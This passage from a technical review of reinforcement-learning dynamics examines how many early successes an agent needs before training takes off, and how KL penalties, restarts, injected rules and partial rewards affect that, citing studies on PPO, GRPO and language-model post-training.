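Repeating problems helped more than the count predicts. With groups of four and a fixed number of groups, six of ten runs took off when the model saw each problem once, eight when it saw each problem eight times, and all ten when it saw each problem 32 times. The count predicted about six in every case. The formula uses the model's initial chance of success, but that chance grows with practice. After 100 steps, it had grown six-fold on problems the model had seen eight times and 2.5-fold on new problems, so the model was not just memorising answers.

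Restarting made recovery less likely. A single long run recovered with nine of ten seeds. Splitting the same budget into two, four or eight runs, each started from the original model, reduced the number of seeds with at least one recovery to seven, five and three respectively. The fitted curve is consistent with this result. If each successful group had an independent chance of starting a recovery, the power in the formula would be 1 and splitting the budget would make no difference. The fitted power of 1.5 means that successes build on one another, and a restart loses that progress.

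Further training succeeded in 21 of 30 runs that had previously failed, compared with nine of ten runs from the original model. With so few runs, the difference could be chance.

### A penalty toward the old policy

A KL penalty toward the original model discourages large changes in any probability, so it may protect a rare action, but it also protects the old habit. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues added a strong penalty, with a coefficient of 1 rather than the more typical 0.04, a run needed about one and a half times as many successful groups. A run with an even chance would drop to roughly three in ten.

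Dividing the advantages by the group's spread raised the requirement about as much as the penalty did. A lower learning rate or a simpler optimiser raised it two- to three-fold. Varying model size from 1.3 to 85 million parameters made no detectable difference. Across 910 runs with thirteen training recipes, the number of successful groups always predicted take-off better than the number of successful attempts or of problems solved at least once.

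Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that a fixed penalty can fail even without sampling noise. They construct a task in which the initial model gives the best response at least one time in six. Plain policy-gradient training steadily raises the average reward, but it first makes the best response exponentially rare and then takes exponentially many steps to recover it. The penalty must be weak enough to let the policy improve, but a penalty that weak counteracts this decline only after the best response has almost disappeared.

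They address this by repeatedly resetting the reference to the latest policy. A strong penalty then limits each stage of training without tying the final policy to the first one. A penalty toward logical rules has a fixed reference, so the nearest equivalent is to reduce the penalty on a schedule.

*Verification with Transfer* (2026) describes a smaller example of models getting stuck on wrong answers. Earlier updates had made the models confident in wrong answers to some practice questions. Every later attempt at those questions failed, so GRPO had nothing to learn from. This happened in 16 of 27 runs, and in 13 with a KL penalty. The paper warns against drawing general conclusions from these runs, partly because its implementation contributed to the problem.

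### What should hold for injected rules

The Deusto experiments used one artificial world and one kind of conflict, and they did not test PPO. The figure of 35 groups is specific to that world and training recipe. Even in that world, the fitted curve failed to predict held-out runs with lower learning rates or other model sizes.

The researchers also tested OLMo-3-7B, a language model with real pre-training. After one failure, it switched tools 95% of the time when its prior was weak and 74% of the time when its prior was strong. But it won only 60% of games with normal locks, mostly because its replies were not valid moves, so they could not train it on the puzzle.

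The basic requirement should still apply to PPO, because with a single reward at the end, a PPO agent also has no reason to prefer the right action until that action has succeeded. The unit of counting should change, since PPO's learned forecast removes the need for a group of attempts at the same problem. *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO with the group method on five classical control tasks, and PPO with its learned forecast did much better on all but CartPole. A PPO agent might therefore need fewer successes than the count suggests, though nobody has measured this.

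Even without groups, a rare action gains probability slowly, as in Shang and colleagues' analysis of reward errors. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three actions. When the best action started at a probability of 1% and the second-best at 5%, the policy needed more than 7,000 steps to escape the second-best action. With those two probabilities swapped, training converged quickly.

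*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) shortens this delay by giving more weight to surprising successes and less to surprising failures. In an image-classification test, a neural network recovered from bad starting policies faster with this change. The paper also gives a counterexample in which the method settles on a worse policy because different states share parameters, as they do in any neural network.

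Small biases from injected rules can add up and lower the expected number of successes. H-PPO-Product can at most halve the probability of an action that the rules do not suggest. If the right path includes two such actions, a wrong rule can cut the chance of success per attempt to a quarter of its original value. In the Deusto puzzle, this lowers the probability of take-off from 97% to 35%. A KoGuN rule at full strength, with initial odds of 1,100 to 1, would reduce the expected number of successes from 102 to less than one. The smaller of these biases would hardly affect an agent with thousands of expected successes.

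An injected rule, unlike a learned habit, can also be removed on schedule. Once H-PPO-Product's guidance ends, the right action regains whatever probability the network gives it. The Deusto models resemble an agent at that point, which still has the habits it formed under the rules. The 21 rescued runs suggest that such an agent may recover if training continues, provided it still tries the right action occasionally. The all-or-nothing pattern is less likely to carry over to DoorKey, because its three rules concern different actions in different situations, and overruling one does not necessarily help the agent overrule another.

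Other studies of language models agree that the starting probability matters, but put the limit in different places:

- Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded models only for producing an exact film quotation. A model that started at about 3.5% learned it after 40 steps without progress, while a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never did.
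- Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, varied how much of the pre-training data presented arithmetic problems in an unfamiliar setting. Reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill to that setting at 0.1% and succeeded at 1%.

These percentages are not directly comparable, since the number of successes also depends on the length of training.

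Clay and colleagues also found an exception. A model can learn behaviour it almost never shows at the start if it receives accurate partial rewards, such as credit for text that comes closer to the quotation. The agent can then learn to prefer the right action before that action has fully succeeded.

Giving partial credit for individual steps still depends on some attempts succeeding, however. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested methods that estimate the value of each step from whether later attempts succeed. On a path-finding task on graphs that the model never solved, these methods failed, as did ordinary training. Mixing in easier versions of the task worked, but only if they required the same skill. When the easier graphs had two branches at the centre, the model learned to check two branches and stop, which did not work on graphs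 with ten.

Using easier tasks to correct a false rule presents the same difficulty. In DoorKey, the agent often succeeds on a grid with one key, but the faulty rule "pick up any key" is correct there, so those successes would reinforce it. The easier task would need at least two keys, so that the agent sometimes succeeds by ignoring the rule.
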